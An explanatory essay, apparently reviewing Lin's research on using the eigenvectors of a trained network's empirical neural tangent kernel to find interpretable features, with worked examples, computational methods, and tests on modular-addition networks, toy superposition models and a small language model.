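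The objection is correct for the kernel at initialization. Lin instead uses the empirical NTK (eNTK), by which she means the same kernel computed from the weights at the end of training. Networks of ordinary width leave the lazy regime, and their kernels change as they learn. If the three-weight network had started with v = 1 and w = (0.5, 0.5), the kernel would have scored A with itself and B with itself at 1.25 each. After training to w = (1, 0), those scores are 2 and 1, because the network now responds only to the first coordinate.

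### The empirical NTK hypothesis

A kernel that reflects learned features is useful here only if it also describes how the network computes its output. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training approximates the trained network, even outside the lazy regime. Lin says researchers have confirmed this in some cases but don't yet know in general when it holds.

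Theory gives partial support. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) considers a network whose kernel hardly changes after some point T in training. From then on the steps add up as before, so the final network is approximately

network at T + a correction from the kernel at T.

This covers only the last stretch of training, when the network may already have learned most of what it will learn. The same paper also argues for a bolder hypothesis, that the kernel from the end of training, T, can replace the network entirely. Canatar and Pehlevan cite earlier work that found the kernel and the network equivalent under certain conditions.

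Much of the evidence consists of matching test accuracies, which is weak evidence because two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time and make different mistakes. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a substitute for each trained network that scores a new input by a weighted sum of its kernel similarities to the training inputs. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the probabilities that the network and its substitute gave to the correct class for each input. The correlation is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

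Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Ignoring ties, the substitute and the network therefore ranked 85% to 94% of input pairs in the same order. The substitute's test accuracy was within about two percentage points of the network's. So the trained kernel contained enough information to imitate these networks fairly well, though not exactly.

However, Engel and colleagues fitted the weights in the sum by further training and rescaled the kernel so that every input had a similarity of 1 with itself, so they didn't test the regression formula itself. Without the rescaling, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for an image classifier, ResNet-18, and from 0.81 to about 0.5 for the language model BERT. The definition Lin uses doesn't include this rescaling.

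The best-known evidence against tangent kernels is less relevant to the hypothesis than it seems. One participant in the discussion below the forum post describes a study in which kernel regression was less accurate than the trained network by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on the CIFAR images and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Those kernels apparently came from initialization. If so, the gaps suggest how much feature learning matters on harder tasks, but they are weak evidence about kernels from the end of training. The hypothesis still has no general guarantee. *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* (2023) notes that the exact match between network and kernel regression holds in the infinite-width limit, but not in general for empirical kernels.

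### From the formula to eigenvectors

Lin then takes the eNTK's eigenvectors as candidate features. The kernel's eigenvalues often fall steeply after the first few. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), for instance, reports fewer than ten eigenvalues between a million and a billion. Lin reasons that if the regression formula describes the network, and a few eigenvectors account for most of the kernel, then a kernel rebuilt from those few should describe the network almost as well. The top eigenvectors would then hold most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

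In the three-weight network, the top eigenvector of the eNTK is proportional to (0.73, 0.27, 1) on A, B and C. As a function of the input, it is 0.73x₁ + 0.27x₂. The top eigenvector of the inputs' Gram matrix is proportional to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which weights the two coordinates equally. So the eNTK's top eigenvector gives more weight to the coordinate that the network uses.

It keeps the other one, because the kernel depends on what a change in the weights could do as well as on what the weights do now. The weight w₂ is zero, but increasing it would make the output depend on x₂, so it contributes to the kernel. Each eigenvector corresponds to a single pattern of weight changes, and its entries are proportional to the resulting changes in the output. For the top eigenvector, the weights v, w₁ and w₂ change in the proportions 1.73, 1.73 and 1.27.

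There is a gap in the argument for keeping only the top eigenvectors. Write u₁, u₂, … for the eigenvectors, scaled to length one. On the training inputs, the regression formula reduces to

f(X) = (u₁·y)u₁ + (u₂·y)u₂ + ….

Because the eigenvalues have cancelled, an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue can still account for a large part of the trained network's output if the targets lie along it. Dropping the eigenvectors with low eigenvalues is safe only when the targets lie mostly along those with high eigenvalues. Canatar and Pehlevan measure this with cumulative power, the share of the target's squared length that the top eigenvectors capture. If the target is the network's outputs on A, B and C, (1, 0, 1), the top eigenvector of the eNTK captures 93% of the squared length, compared with 75% for the top eigenvector of the Gram matrix.

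Even where the condition holds, the formula only implies that the output is some combination of the eigenvectors. Any other set of axes for the same subspace would serve as well, so the formula gives no reason to expect each eigenvector to match a property that a person would recognise. Lin's use of eigendirections is a conjecture that the theory motivates but does not imply. Some of her networks train on a different loss from the one in the derivation, and none is in the lazy regime, so she writes that "the theory should be taken only as initial motivation".

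### Earlier evidence from image models

Other researchers had already looked at how tangent kernels change during training. Canatar and Pehlevan trained a network with four hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and compared its kernel with a target kernel, which scores two images 1 if they show the same digit and 0 otherwise. Their measure, kernel-target alignment, is in effect the cosine similarity between two matrices:

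alignment = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁²) Tr(K₂²)).

They first centred both kernels to remove any constant part. Without centring, the three-weight network's eNTK has an alignment of 0.92 with the output pattern (1, 0, 1), compared with 0.79 for the inputs' Gram matrix. In the digit network, the alignment rose during training, and the kernel came to depend on a few eigenvectors.

This is encouraging, since the kernel comes to reflect the task. But with ten classes, a kernel that matched the target perfectly would have only ten nonzero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors would contain only the class labels, not the steps between input and answer. Good alignment also doesn't establish that a network generalizes well. Canatar and Pehlevan compared activation kernels for 36 image classifiers, and one had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images but a test accuracy of only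 75.2%.

Lin names two 2022 studies as the closest to hers, one by Tsilivis and Kempe and one by Loo and colleagues. Both groups treated kernel eigenvectors as candidate features in small image networks and displayed them as pictures. They did this as part of research on adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool with altered images.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) used a similar definition to study shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of their datasets, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, but only 5% of the digits from 5 to 9 did. They mapped which pixels each feature depended on and found that the features with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the patch. In photographs of birds, the top features depended mainly on the background.

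Their analysis of linear networks explains why. Suppose the data form two clusters with perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance around each centre is 0.1 in every direction. If one cluster holds 95% of the data, the direction towards its centre has an eigenvalue of 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05, and the direction towards the other centre has an eigenvalue of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Ranking by eigenvalue therefore puts the common pattern far above the rare one, even if the task depends on the rare one.

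This can help interpretability, because a researcher would want to know if a network relies on a patch. But a common pattern can get a large eigenvalue even when the network ignores it. If the three-weight network's dataset contained ten copies of B instead of one, the top eigenvector would become 0.22x₁ + 0.78x₂, which mostly depends on x₂, the coordinate the network doesn't use.

### Computing the eigenvectors

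A network with C outputs has a kernel value for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs, so on N inputs the eNTK has N × N × C × C entries. To take eigenvectors, a researcher must first turn it into an ordinary matrix. Lin uses two ways of doing so:

- The **per-class** eNTK keeps one output and compares its gradients across inputs, which gives an N-by-N matrix. A researcher can also average these matrices over all the outputs.
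- The **flattened** eNTK treats every combination of input and output as a separate item, which gives an NC-by-NC matrix.

Both the per-class kernel and the flattened kernel can be made **layerwise** by summing over the weights in only one layer or one weight matrix. The layerwise kernels add up to the full one. An eigenvector of a per-class kernel gives each input one number, as a candidate feature should. An eigenvector of the flattened kernel gives each input C numbers, so it needs further processing before it can be compared with a property of the inputs.

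A new input's score is the same weighted sum of similarities as with a Gram matrix, divided by the eigenvalue to put it on the original scale. For the input (2, 0) in the three-weight network, the similarities to A, B and C are 4, 0 and 4, so the score is (4 × 0.73 + 4 × 1)/4.73 = 1.46. This is twice the value for A, as it should be.

For small networks, this takes a few lines of code. Language models are harder because the Jacobian J has a row for every combination of input and output and a column for every weight. For a model with 270 million weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, J would have 27 trillion entries for a single input, or about 108,000 GB at four bytes each.

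Lanczos iteration avoids storing it. This method finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors, and the kernel is JJᵀ, so each product takes two steps:

1. Compute Jᵀu, where u has one entry per row of J. This is the gradient of a single number, the sum of the outputs weighted by u, so ordinary backward passes are enough.
2. Multiply the result by J. This gives the rate at which each output changes when the weights move along that gradient, which software can also compute without writing out J.

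Repeated multiplication moves almost any starting vector closer to the direction of the top eigenvector. If we start from (1, 1, 1) in the small example and rescale each product so its last entry is 1, the first three products are (0.67, 0.33, 1), (0.71, 0.29, 1) and (0.73, 0.27, 1). Lanczos iteration also uses the intermediate vectors, so it converges faster and returns several eigenvectors at once.

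A language model's outputs allow a further saving. It has one output for each token in its vocabulary, and it gets them all by multiplying the final residual stream r(x) by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U. For any weights that come before this matrix,

gradient of output i = Σ_a (W_U)_ia × gradient of r_a.

If the residual stream has 640 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a researcher needs gradients for 640 quantities instead of 100,000. The researcher can then sum the per-class kernels over the whole vocabulary by combining the 640 sets of gradients using the 640-by-640 matrix W_UᵀW_U.

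Other approximations change the kernel itself. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) uses the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√width for networks with standard random weights, but this may not hold after training. If training made a network's two outputs exact opposites, their sum would be constant and the approximation would be zero for every pair of inputs. Engel and colleagues instead compressed each gradient to 10,240 numbers with a random matrix, which roughly preserves inner products. For ResNet-18, this cut the computing time from 389 hours to 1.12, while the correlation with the network fell only from 0.78 to 0.74.

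### What a layerwise kernel contains

The layerwise version is easier to interpret, because it separates into two familiar parts. Suppose a weight matrix W receives activations r(x) and produces z = Wr(x). Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to z. The gradient with respect to one entry of W is then the product of an entry of g(x) and an entry of r(x), so

K_W(x, x′) = [g(x)·g(x′)] × [r(x)·r(x′)].

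The second bracket is the Gram matrix of the activations that enter W. The first bracket compares how the rest of the network responds to W's output. Two inputs count as similar only if both brackets are large. If their activations have an inner product of 0.9, but later layers respond to one input along (1, 0) and to the other along (0, 1), their similarity is zero. When a transformer applies W at several positions in a text, the kernel sums these products over pairs of positions.

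In the three-weight network, the kernel for w alone is the inputs' Gram matrix, because the later part of the network treats every input alike. The kernel for v alone is x₁x₁′, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is exactly (1, 0, 1), the coordinate the network uses. The full eNTK is the sum of these two kernels, so its top eigenvector lies between their eigenvectors.

Lin works out the factors for a transformer with one layer and no normalisation steps:

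| Weight matrix | Activation factor | Gradient factor | Eigenvectors for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Final residual stream | 1 for the same token, 0 for different tokens | Same as uncentred PCA on the residual stream |
| MLP output | MLP neurons | Constant for each pair of tokens | Same as uncentred PCA on the neurons |
| MLP input | Residual stream entering the MLP | Depends on which neurons both inputs activate | Different from PCA |

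For the unembedding matrix, the output is a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, so its gradient with respect to those weights is the residual stream. The kernel is therefore the Gram matrix of the residual stream activations, and any features it finds at this layer could also be found with uncentred PCA. In deeper transformers, later blocks also process an earlier MLP's output, so the gradient for that MLP's output matrix includes a factor that varies with the input.

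The last layer's kernel also has PCA's weaknesses. In the earlier network that computes x² from three neurons, the top eigenvector of the kernel for the output weights misses x², as PCA did. Because the activations are not centred, a large mean activation can also make the top eigenvector nearly constant across inputs, so that it detects no feature.

Engel and colleagues compared the last layer's kernel with their version of the full kernel. The full kernel had the higher rank correlation with the network, at 0.78 against 0.63 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 against 0.52 for BERT. But the last layer's kernel reproduced BERT's specific mistakes more often.

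The two kernels differed most in an experiment with sabotaged data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of a classifier's training images and relabelled them all as one class. To detect test images with the square, they flagged any image for which three of the five most similar training images were sabotaged. With the full kernel, they found all the altered images with almost no false alarms. With the last layer's kernel, they found about half, and fewer than 2% of the flagged images were altered. A sum of activation Gram matrices from several layers did almost as well as the full kernel, so the advantage may have come mainly from looking at earlier layers rather than from using gradients.

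### Choices left to the researcher

Lin's method returns a ranked list without labels, but the list depends on decisions that the theory doesn't settle, such as which version of the kernel to use. In an image classifier, the per-class kernel for "dog" reflects only what affects the "dog" score, while an average over classes favours whatever affects many scores or affects a few strongly.

The researcher also has to decide which weights to include. Two networks that compute the same function can have different full kernels. Setting v = 2 and w = (0.5, 0) in the three-weight network leaves every output unchanged, but the top eigenvector of the eNTK moves from (0.73, 0.27, 1) to (0.52, 0.48, 1). Setting v = 0.5 and w = (2, 0) moves it to (0.97, 0.03, 1). The layerwise kernels avoid this problem, because rescaling a whole layer multiplies each of them by a constant and doesn't change their eigenvectors.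 Lin also prefers them because the eigenvalues of different layers in her transformer experiment differ by orders of magnitude, so the layer with the largest eigenvalues would dominate the full kernel. But layerwise kernels give a separate list of candidates for each layer, and the researcher has to decide which layers to trust.

The eigenvectors depend on the inputs as well as the weights, as the ten copies of B showed. Children's stories and legal contracts would give different eigenvectors for the same language model, and a property that never varies in a dataset can't stand out in that dataset's eigenvectors.

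Lin decides how many eigendirections to keep by looking for a cliff, a large drop in the ordered eigenvalues. As a rough rule, the drop should be more than twice the average of the drops on either side of it. With eigenvalues of 10, 9.5, 9, 2 and 1.8, the drop from 9 to 2 is 20 times that average, so she would keep the first three. Real spectra aren't always so clear, and without a cliff, choosing the cut-off takes judgement.

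We still have to choose axes within the subspace. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, so a property may show up as very low scores instead of high ones. As with any kernel, nearly equal eigenvalues leave the axes undetermined, so a real feature may be spread over several eigenvectors. In her experiment on modular addition, Lin finds a suitable rotation of the axes by looking for patterns that vary smoothly with the numbers being added. She can do this because she already knows what kind of feature to expect.

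## Checking kernel candidates against networks whose algorithm is known

Small networks that add modulo a prime are useful for checking a method that proposes features, because researchers have already worked out how these networks compute their answers. Lin tests the empirical NTK on an MLP and a transformer, both trained to add modulo 29. Early versions of her paper also include a test on the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition.

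### How the MLP adds

The MLP receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 28. Its input has 58 entries, all zero except for a 1 that marks a and a 1 that marks b. Each of the 512 hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of these entries and squares it. The 29 outputs, one for each possible answer, are weighted sums of the squares. Lin trains the network on 70% of the 29² = 841 possible inputs.

This network groks. It first gets every training example right while its test accuracy stays at 0%, and later its test accuracy rises suddenly to 100%. Lin takes the algorithm it ends up with from a 2023 paper by Andrey Gromov, who found weights that solve the problem exactly and that trained networks come close to. It works as follows:

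1. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k from 1 to 14 and two phases, φ and ψ. Before squaring, its value is cos(2πka/29 + φ) + cos(2πkb/29 + ψ).
2. Squaring this multiplies the two waves together. Since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), the result contains a wave in a + b and a wave in a − b, along with waves in a alone and b alone.
3. For the answer q, the output layer multiplies the neuron by cos(2πkq/29 + φ + ψ). One of the resulting terms is cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29), in which the phases have cancelled. The other terms keep phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they nearly cancel when the network adds up many neurons.
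4. Adding the surviving terms over all 14 frequencies gives 14 if q is the correct answer and −0.5 if it isn't.

For 20 + 15 modulo 29, the correct answer, 6, gets a score of 14 and the other 28 answers get −0.5 each, up to a common scale. Frequencies above 14 would add nothing because they produce the same waves on whole numbers as the lower frequencies.

The algorithm therefore uses four families of features: waves in a, in b, in a + b and in a − b. A wave with an arbitrary phase is a mixture of a cosine and a sine, so each family takes up 2 × 14 = 28 dimensions.

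### Two blocks of 56 eigendirections

Lin computed the per-class kernel of the trained network, averaged it over the 29 outputs, and sorted its eigenvalues. They form two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Each block is the right size to hold two of the four families.

She measured subspace overlap to see which families the blocks hold. This overlap is the sum of squared inner products between the directions in a block and those in a family, and its maximum is 28. Two unrelated subspaces of these sizes would have an expected overlap of 56 × 28/841, or about 1.9, and her random controls were close to that.

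| Block | Overlap with waves in a | Overlap with waves in a + b | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (larger eigenvalues) | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Lower (smaller eigenvalues) | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The upper block captures 98% of the space of waves in a, and the lower block captures 95% of the space of waves in a + b. Lin also reports that the upper block aligns strongly with waves in b, and the lower block with waves in a − b. She also computed the spectrum for the moduli 19, 23 and 31 and found two blocks each time, with the expected sizes of 36, 44 and 60.

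The upper block overlaps with the waves in a and b even before training, when the weights are random, so these numbers don't clearly show that the method succeeds.

### Why the upper block exists before training

Lin explains this with the formula for the kernel of the first layer's weights. For a single output, it is

K(x, x′) = 4 (x·x′) × Σ (output weight)² × (neuron's sum on x) × (neuron's sum on x′),

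where the sum runs over the hidden neurons, and a neuron's sum is its value before squaring. The factor x·x′ counts how many numbers the two inputs share in the same position. It is 2 for identical inputs, 1 for (3, 5) and (3, 8), and 0 for (3, 5) and (4, 8). It doesn't depend on the weights. At the start of training, no value of a or b is special, so the kernel stays roughly the same if we shift every a or every b by the same amount. Waves are approximate eigenvectors of any kernel with this symmetry.

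Her paper leaves the fuller analysis for later, but the calculation is short for a very wide network whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. A neuron's sum on x is its weight for a plus its weight for b. Its sums on two inputs are correlated only through the weights that both inputs use, so the average of their product is proportional to x·x′. The kernel multiplies this average by another factor of x·x′, so it is proportional to (x·x′)². Up to a constant factor, its entries are 4 for an input with itself, 1 for two inputs that share one number and 0 for all other pairs.

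To find the eigenvalues, take a pattern h(a) that depends only on a and averages zero, and multiply it by the kernel. At the input (a, b), the input itself contributes 4h(a). The 28 other inputs with the same a contribute h(a) each. The 28 other inputs with the same b contribute the remaining values of h, which add up to −h(a). The total is (4 + 28 − 1)h(a) = 31h(a), so every such pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 31. The same reasoning covers the remaining patterns:

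| Pattern over the 841 inputs | Dimensions | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Depends only on a or only on b, with mean zero | 56 | 31 |
| Averages zero over a for each b, and over b for each a | 784 | 2 |

The kernel for the second layer's weights adds another multiple of (x·x′)² and a constant, so the full kernel has the same eigenvectors, and only the constant pattern gets a further boost. In a network with 512 neurons, the eigenvalues would scatter around these values, but the gap between 31 and 2 is wide enough to leave a distinct block of 56.

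This calculation doesn't use the labels, so a network about to learn multiplication or a random table of answers, rather than addition, would start with the same block. The block shows that functions of a alone and of b alone will be prominent, but it contains all such functions, and waves are only one way to describe that space. The 29 detectors for a = 0, a = 1 and so on, each with its average subtracted, span the same 28 dimensions as the waves in a, so they would get the same overlap of 27.54. The block therefore only partly supports Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialization.

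Multiplication modulo 29 illustrates why this matters. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 2 modulo 29, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. A network could multiply using waves in the exponents, which look nothing like waves in a. The upper block would also contain those waves.

Training needn't change this block much. If the trained network uses all 14 frequencies equally, the waves in its neurons' sums combine into approximately a detector for shared numbers, for the same reason that only the correct answer gets a high score. The eigenvalues of the first layer's kernel then have the ratio 56 : 29 : 2 instead of 60 : 31 : 2. The overlap of 27.54 after training therefore mostly reflects the input encoding and the network's architecture.

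### Finding single waves by smoothness

An earlier version of the paper tried to extract individual waves from the upper block. Because so many eigenvalues in the block are nearly equal, the eigenvectors are mixtures of waves, and Lin looked for a better set of axes. She gave each pattern v a roughness score,

roughness in a = Σ (v(a, b) − v(a + 1, b))²,

where the sum runs over all inputs and 28 is followed by 0. A pattern that depends only on b has a score of zero. A wave in a with length one and frequency k has a score of 2 − 2 cos(2πk/29), which is 0.05 for the slowest wave and 3.99 for the fastest. She rotated the axes so that they ran from the smoothest pattern to the roughest, then took the smoother half, which should hold the waves in b, and sorted it again by roughness in b. The new axes matched single frequencies cleanly.

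This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the procedure would return waves from any space that contains all functions of a and all functions of b. On a circle of 29 points, a roughness score like this one always picks out waves. If the score had compared a with 2a instead of a + 1, the same block would have produced waves in the exponents, the features suited to multiplication. The score, not the kernel, determined which of these two sets of features appeared.

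Lin acknowledged that she had imposed smoothness by hand, though without assuming full knowledge of the Fourier features. As a "naive first idea" to avoid this, she proposed treating inputs as neighbours if their rows in the kernel look similar. In the Gaussian calculation above, this method wouldn't recover the order of the numbers, because (3, 5) is equally similar to (4, 5) and (20, 5). It could work in a network whose trained kernel gives more weight to some frequencies than others.

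### What training adds

The lower block is more informative because it depends on what the network has learned. Before training, the 784 patterns that depend on a and b jointly all have about the same eigenvalue. We can build them by multiplying each of the 28 waves in a by each of the 28 waves in b. The waves in a + b and a − b come only from products of two waves with the same frequency. There are 4 such products for each of 14 frequencies, or 56 in total. Training raised the eigenvalues of these 56 patterns above those of the other 728.

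Half of this result could arise without the Fourier algorithm. The label for the answer q is 1 on inputs with a + b = q and 0 elsewhere. With their averages subtracted, the 29 labels span the same space as the waves in a + b. An overlap of 26.53 with that space therefore shows that the kernel has aligned with the correct answers, but not how the network computes them. Canatar and Pehlevan found the same kind of alignment for handwritten digits.

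The waves in a − b are better evidence about the algorithm. They don't appear in the labels, so a researcher who knew only the task would have no reason to expect them. The algorithm produces them as a by-product when it squares a sum of two waves. Finding them near the top of the spectrum suggests that the kernel picks up steps inside the calculation as well as its result. But the output layer cancels these waves, so a candidate can rank high without being useful to the network.

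Uncentred PCA on the squared neurons might have found the lower block too, because it gives the same eigenvectors as the second layer's part of the per-class kernel.

The lower block also changes during grokking. In the reported run, test accuracy starts rising sharply around epoch 75 and reaches its maximum around epoch 100. At each checkpoint, Lin measured the overlap between eigendirections 57 to 112 and the waves in a + b. The overlap is small at initialization, as it should be, since 56 directions drawn at random from the 784 joint patterns would have an expected overlap of 56 × 28/784 = 2. It then rises smoothly until about the end of the transition, fastest near the transition's start.

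Her earlier version described the same process differently. She compared the rotated eigenvectors at several checkpoints and concluded that nothing special happened to them during grokking. Their alignment with the sum and difference waves was visible well before the transition and kept improving after it, but the lower block's eigenvalues jumped in size at the transition. The two accounts are compatible, because a smooth curve can still have a steepest point. A sudden jump in the eigenvalues would mark the moment of grokking, while gradual alignment suggests that the network was building the general solution before its test accuracy improved.

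The overlap has limits as an early warning. Computing it requires knowing the waves in a + b, or equivalently the correct answers on all 841 inputs, including those held out for testing. Also, a researcher can recognise a peak in the rate of change only after the rate has started to fall.

### A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

The MLP uses every frequency, so each family of waves fills a whole space of functions, and measuring overlap cannot distinguish waves from another description of the same space. A transformer trained on the same task learns only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. It is a sharper test because the kernel has to find the right frequencies among the 14 possible ones to do well.

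Lin's transformer has one block, with 4 attention heads, 256 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the last position. She trained it on half of the 841 pairs. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out the algorithm of such networks in 2023:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a and b by cosines and sines at a few key frequencies.
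2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cosines and sines of a + b at the same frequencies.
3. The MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix turn these into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29) for each possible answer c and add up the results over the key frequencies.

The run she reports in detail has two key frequencies, k = 1 and k = 12. If both count equally, the correct answer scores 1 + 1 = 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 2 or 5, score about 1.38. Two frequencies are therefore enough to pick out the right answer, though by a smaller margin than with 14.

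Lin compared the top five eigendirections of each layerwise kernel with four target patterns, called "paired waves" below. Each key frequency k has two paired waves, cos(2πka/29) + cos(2πkb/29) and the same expression with sines. "Sum waves" are cosines and sines of a + b. The maximum overlap with the four paired waves is 4.

The overlap was 3.86 for the value and output weights of the attention heads, 3.89 for the MLP's input weights and 3.90 for its output weights. The overlaps with the sum waves and with waves in a − b were at most 0.12. Random controls gave about 0.15, more than the 0.02 expected for 841 inputs, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

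A stricter baseline tests only whether the kernel picks out the right frequencies. It assumes that the symmetry of addition guarantees top eigendirections of the form u(a) + u(b), where u is a function with mean zero. These patterns span 28 dimensions, so five random directions among them would have an expected overlap of 5 × 4/28 = 0.71 with the four target patterns. The actual overlaps are more than five times as large, so the kernels single out the frequencies that this network uses.

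Lin tracked the overlap between the top five eigendirections and the sum waves at the unembedding matrix throughout training. As in the MLP, the overlap changes, and it rises fastest near the start of grokking, around epoch 200 in this run.

At some layers, the kernels again offer no improvement over PCA. The kernels for the unembedding matrix and the MLP's output weights are equivalent to uncentred PCA for a single output, so uncentred PCA would give the same overlap of 3.90. The kernels for the attention weights and the MLP's input weights also use gradients that vary with the input. But the waves are already present in the activations that enter these layers, so high overlaps alone can't show that the gradients helped.

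### Weaker results from other seeds

Lin repeated the experiment with the next four random seeds and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. A network with n key frequencies has 2n target patterns of each kind, so the maximum overlap is 2n. She took the leading group of eigendirections for each layer, and also the next group for the MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix. She gives the size of the leading group as n + 1, but that would limit the overlap to 5 in run 1, where she reports values above 7. She presumably meant 2n + 1, which matches the five directions in the main run.

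| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 96.9% | 67.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Key frequencies | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum overlap | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Attention value and output weights, paired waves | 6.65 | 5.03 | 3.73 | 4.65 |
| MLP input weights, paired waves | 7.34 | 5.45 | 3.82 | 4.63 |
| MLP output weights, leading group, paired waves | 7.28 | 5.33 | 2.92 | 3.72 |
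| MLP output weights, next group, sum waves | 4.35 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Unembedding, leading group, sum waves | 6.41 | 4.36 | 3.94 | 4.26 |
| Unembedding, next group, paired waves | 6.90 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 3.62 |

Lin concludes that the pattern is robust across runs. The same kind of wave appears in the same place each time, and all the overlaps are far above the random controls, which never exceed 0.30. But the strength of the match varies a lot. Run 3, the only one with perfect test accuracy, has nearly complete overlaps at the unembedding matrix. In run 2, where test accuracy is only two thirds, the overlaps at that matrix are little more than half the maximum.

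The next group for the MLP's output weights has the weakest match in every run, and the match falls below half the maximum in runs 2 and 4. Waves in a − b account for part of the shortfall in runs 1 and 4, where their overlaps with this group are 2.43 and 1.59. These waves may again be by-products of multiplying waves.

The lower overlaps have at least two possible explanations. The known algorithm describes networks that have finished grokking, and a network with 67% test accuracy may still rely partly on memorised examples. Its kernel could then accurately reflect a messier calculation. Alternatively, the kernel may be less reliable when it has more frequencies to separate. Run 2 has both low accuracy and four key frequencies, so it fits either explanation. Run 1 also has four key frequencies, but its overlaps are mostly above 80% of the maximum. This favours the first explanation, but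 one run is only slight evidence.

Lin used the number of key frequencies to decide how many eigendirections to keep, and she compared those eigendirections with waves at exactly the key frequencies. Someone who didn't know the algorithm would also have a harder task than this table suggests, because they would have to find the cut-off from the eigenvalues and then recognise the mixtures of waves in the eigendirections.

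### Toy Models of Superposition

The first version of the paper had no transformer. Alongside the MLP it tested networks from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and try to recover it. For an input x, the output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Lin used 50 features and varied both the number of hidden dimensions and the sparsity of the inputs. The features differ in importance. The training loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by 0.8 times the factor for the one before, so an error on the last feature counts for less than a fifty-thousandth as much as an equal error on the first.

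The eigenvalues of these networks' flattened kernel dropped sharply at two points. The number of eigenvalues before the first drop tracked the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the number before the second tracked the total number of features.

Lin's formula for this kernel suggests why the first count works. If each input contains only one feature and the ReLU removes all interference with the other outputs, two inputs that contain feature s at strengths u and v have a kernel value of 4uv‖W_s‖² at output s, where W_s is the direction that stores the feature. Inputs with different features have a kernel value of zero. Each stored feature therefore contributes one eigendirection, and a feature that the network doesn't store contributes none, because its W_s is zero. This holds even if the network stores more features than it has hidden dimensions, when PCA on the hidden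 activations would yield fewer directions than features.

To get individual eigenvectors to match individual features, Lin had to multiply the gradient of output i by 0.8^(βi/2) before building the kernel. She reasoned that the formula from NTK theory assumes an ordinary squared error, whereas these networks weight the errors by importance. After this rescaling, the top eigenvectors aligned with the features for both sparse and dense inputs.

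The theory suggests β = 1, which absorbs the importance weights exactly. Lin tried several values and used 0.3 to illustrate the alignment. Relative to the first feature's gradient, the rescaling shrinks the last feature's gradient to about 0.4% of its original size at β = 1, but only to about 19% at β = 0.3. The rescaling may also help for a reason unrelated to the loss. If all stored features have similar norms, their eigenvalues are nearly equal and the eigenvectors can mix the features. Multiplying each output by a different number separates the eigenvalues, but it uses knowledge of which output belongs to which feature, which a researcher wouldn't have for an unfamiliar network.

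A more basic limit of this test is that each output in these networks is trained to reproduce one feature, so the list of features is the same as the list of targets. A kernel that aligns with the correct answers will therefore match the features, as with the waves in a + b. The networks are a good test of whether the method works under superposition, but a weak test of whether it can discover unlabelled features. Lin proposed further tests on toy networks with composed or hierarchical features, and on toy models of the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders.

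The May 2026 version omits *Toy Models of Superposition*. It keeps the MLP, reports the MLP's subspace overlaps in a table, and adds the transformer and a pretrained language model, Gemma-3-270M. Lin's abstract on the ICML website lists the same three settings.

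## Checking kernel candidates in a language model

In modular addition, Lin knew which features to look for. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so with Gemma-3-270M she looked for the grammar of the next word, which software can label independently. She had only a slight hint that this might work. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a forum post about her toy experiments, she cites a 2022 study in which Malladi and colleagues found that kernel regression with the eNTK of a pretrained language model tracked how well the model performed after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). This result concerns the kernel as a whole, not its individual eigenvectors.

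### The windows and their labels

Lin's data come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. She took 1,024 windows of 64 tokens each and had Gemma predict the word after each window. She labeled parts of speech with Stanza, a program that tags words with their grammatical properties. There are 128 windows for each of eight parts of speech: adverbs, conjunctions, determiners (such as "the" or "my"), nouns, pronouns, proper nouns, punctuation and verbs. She included a window under a part of speech only if the story's next word and Gemma's predicted word both belonged to it.

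Stanza also tags finer properties of the predicted word, such as number and tense. Lin kept the properties that passed a threshold of 30 windows and 12 different words, unless they nearly duplicated another label. For example, she dropped a property if more than 90% of the words that had it were verbs and more than 90% of the verbs had it. Six properties remained, bringing the total to 14 labels.

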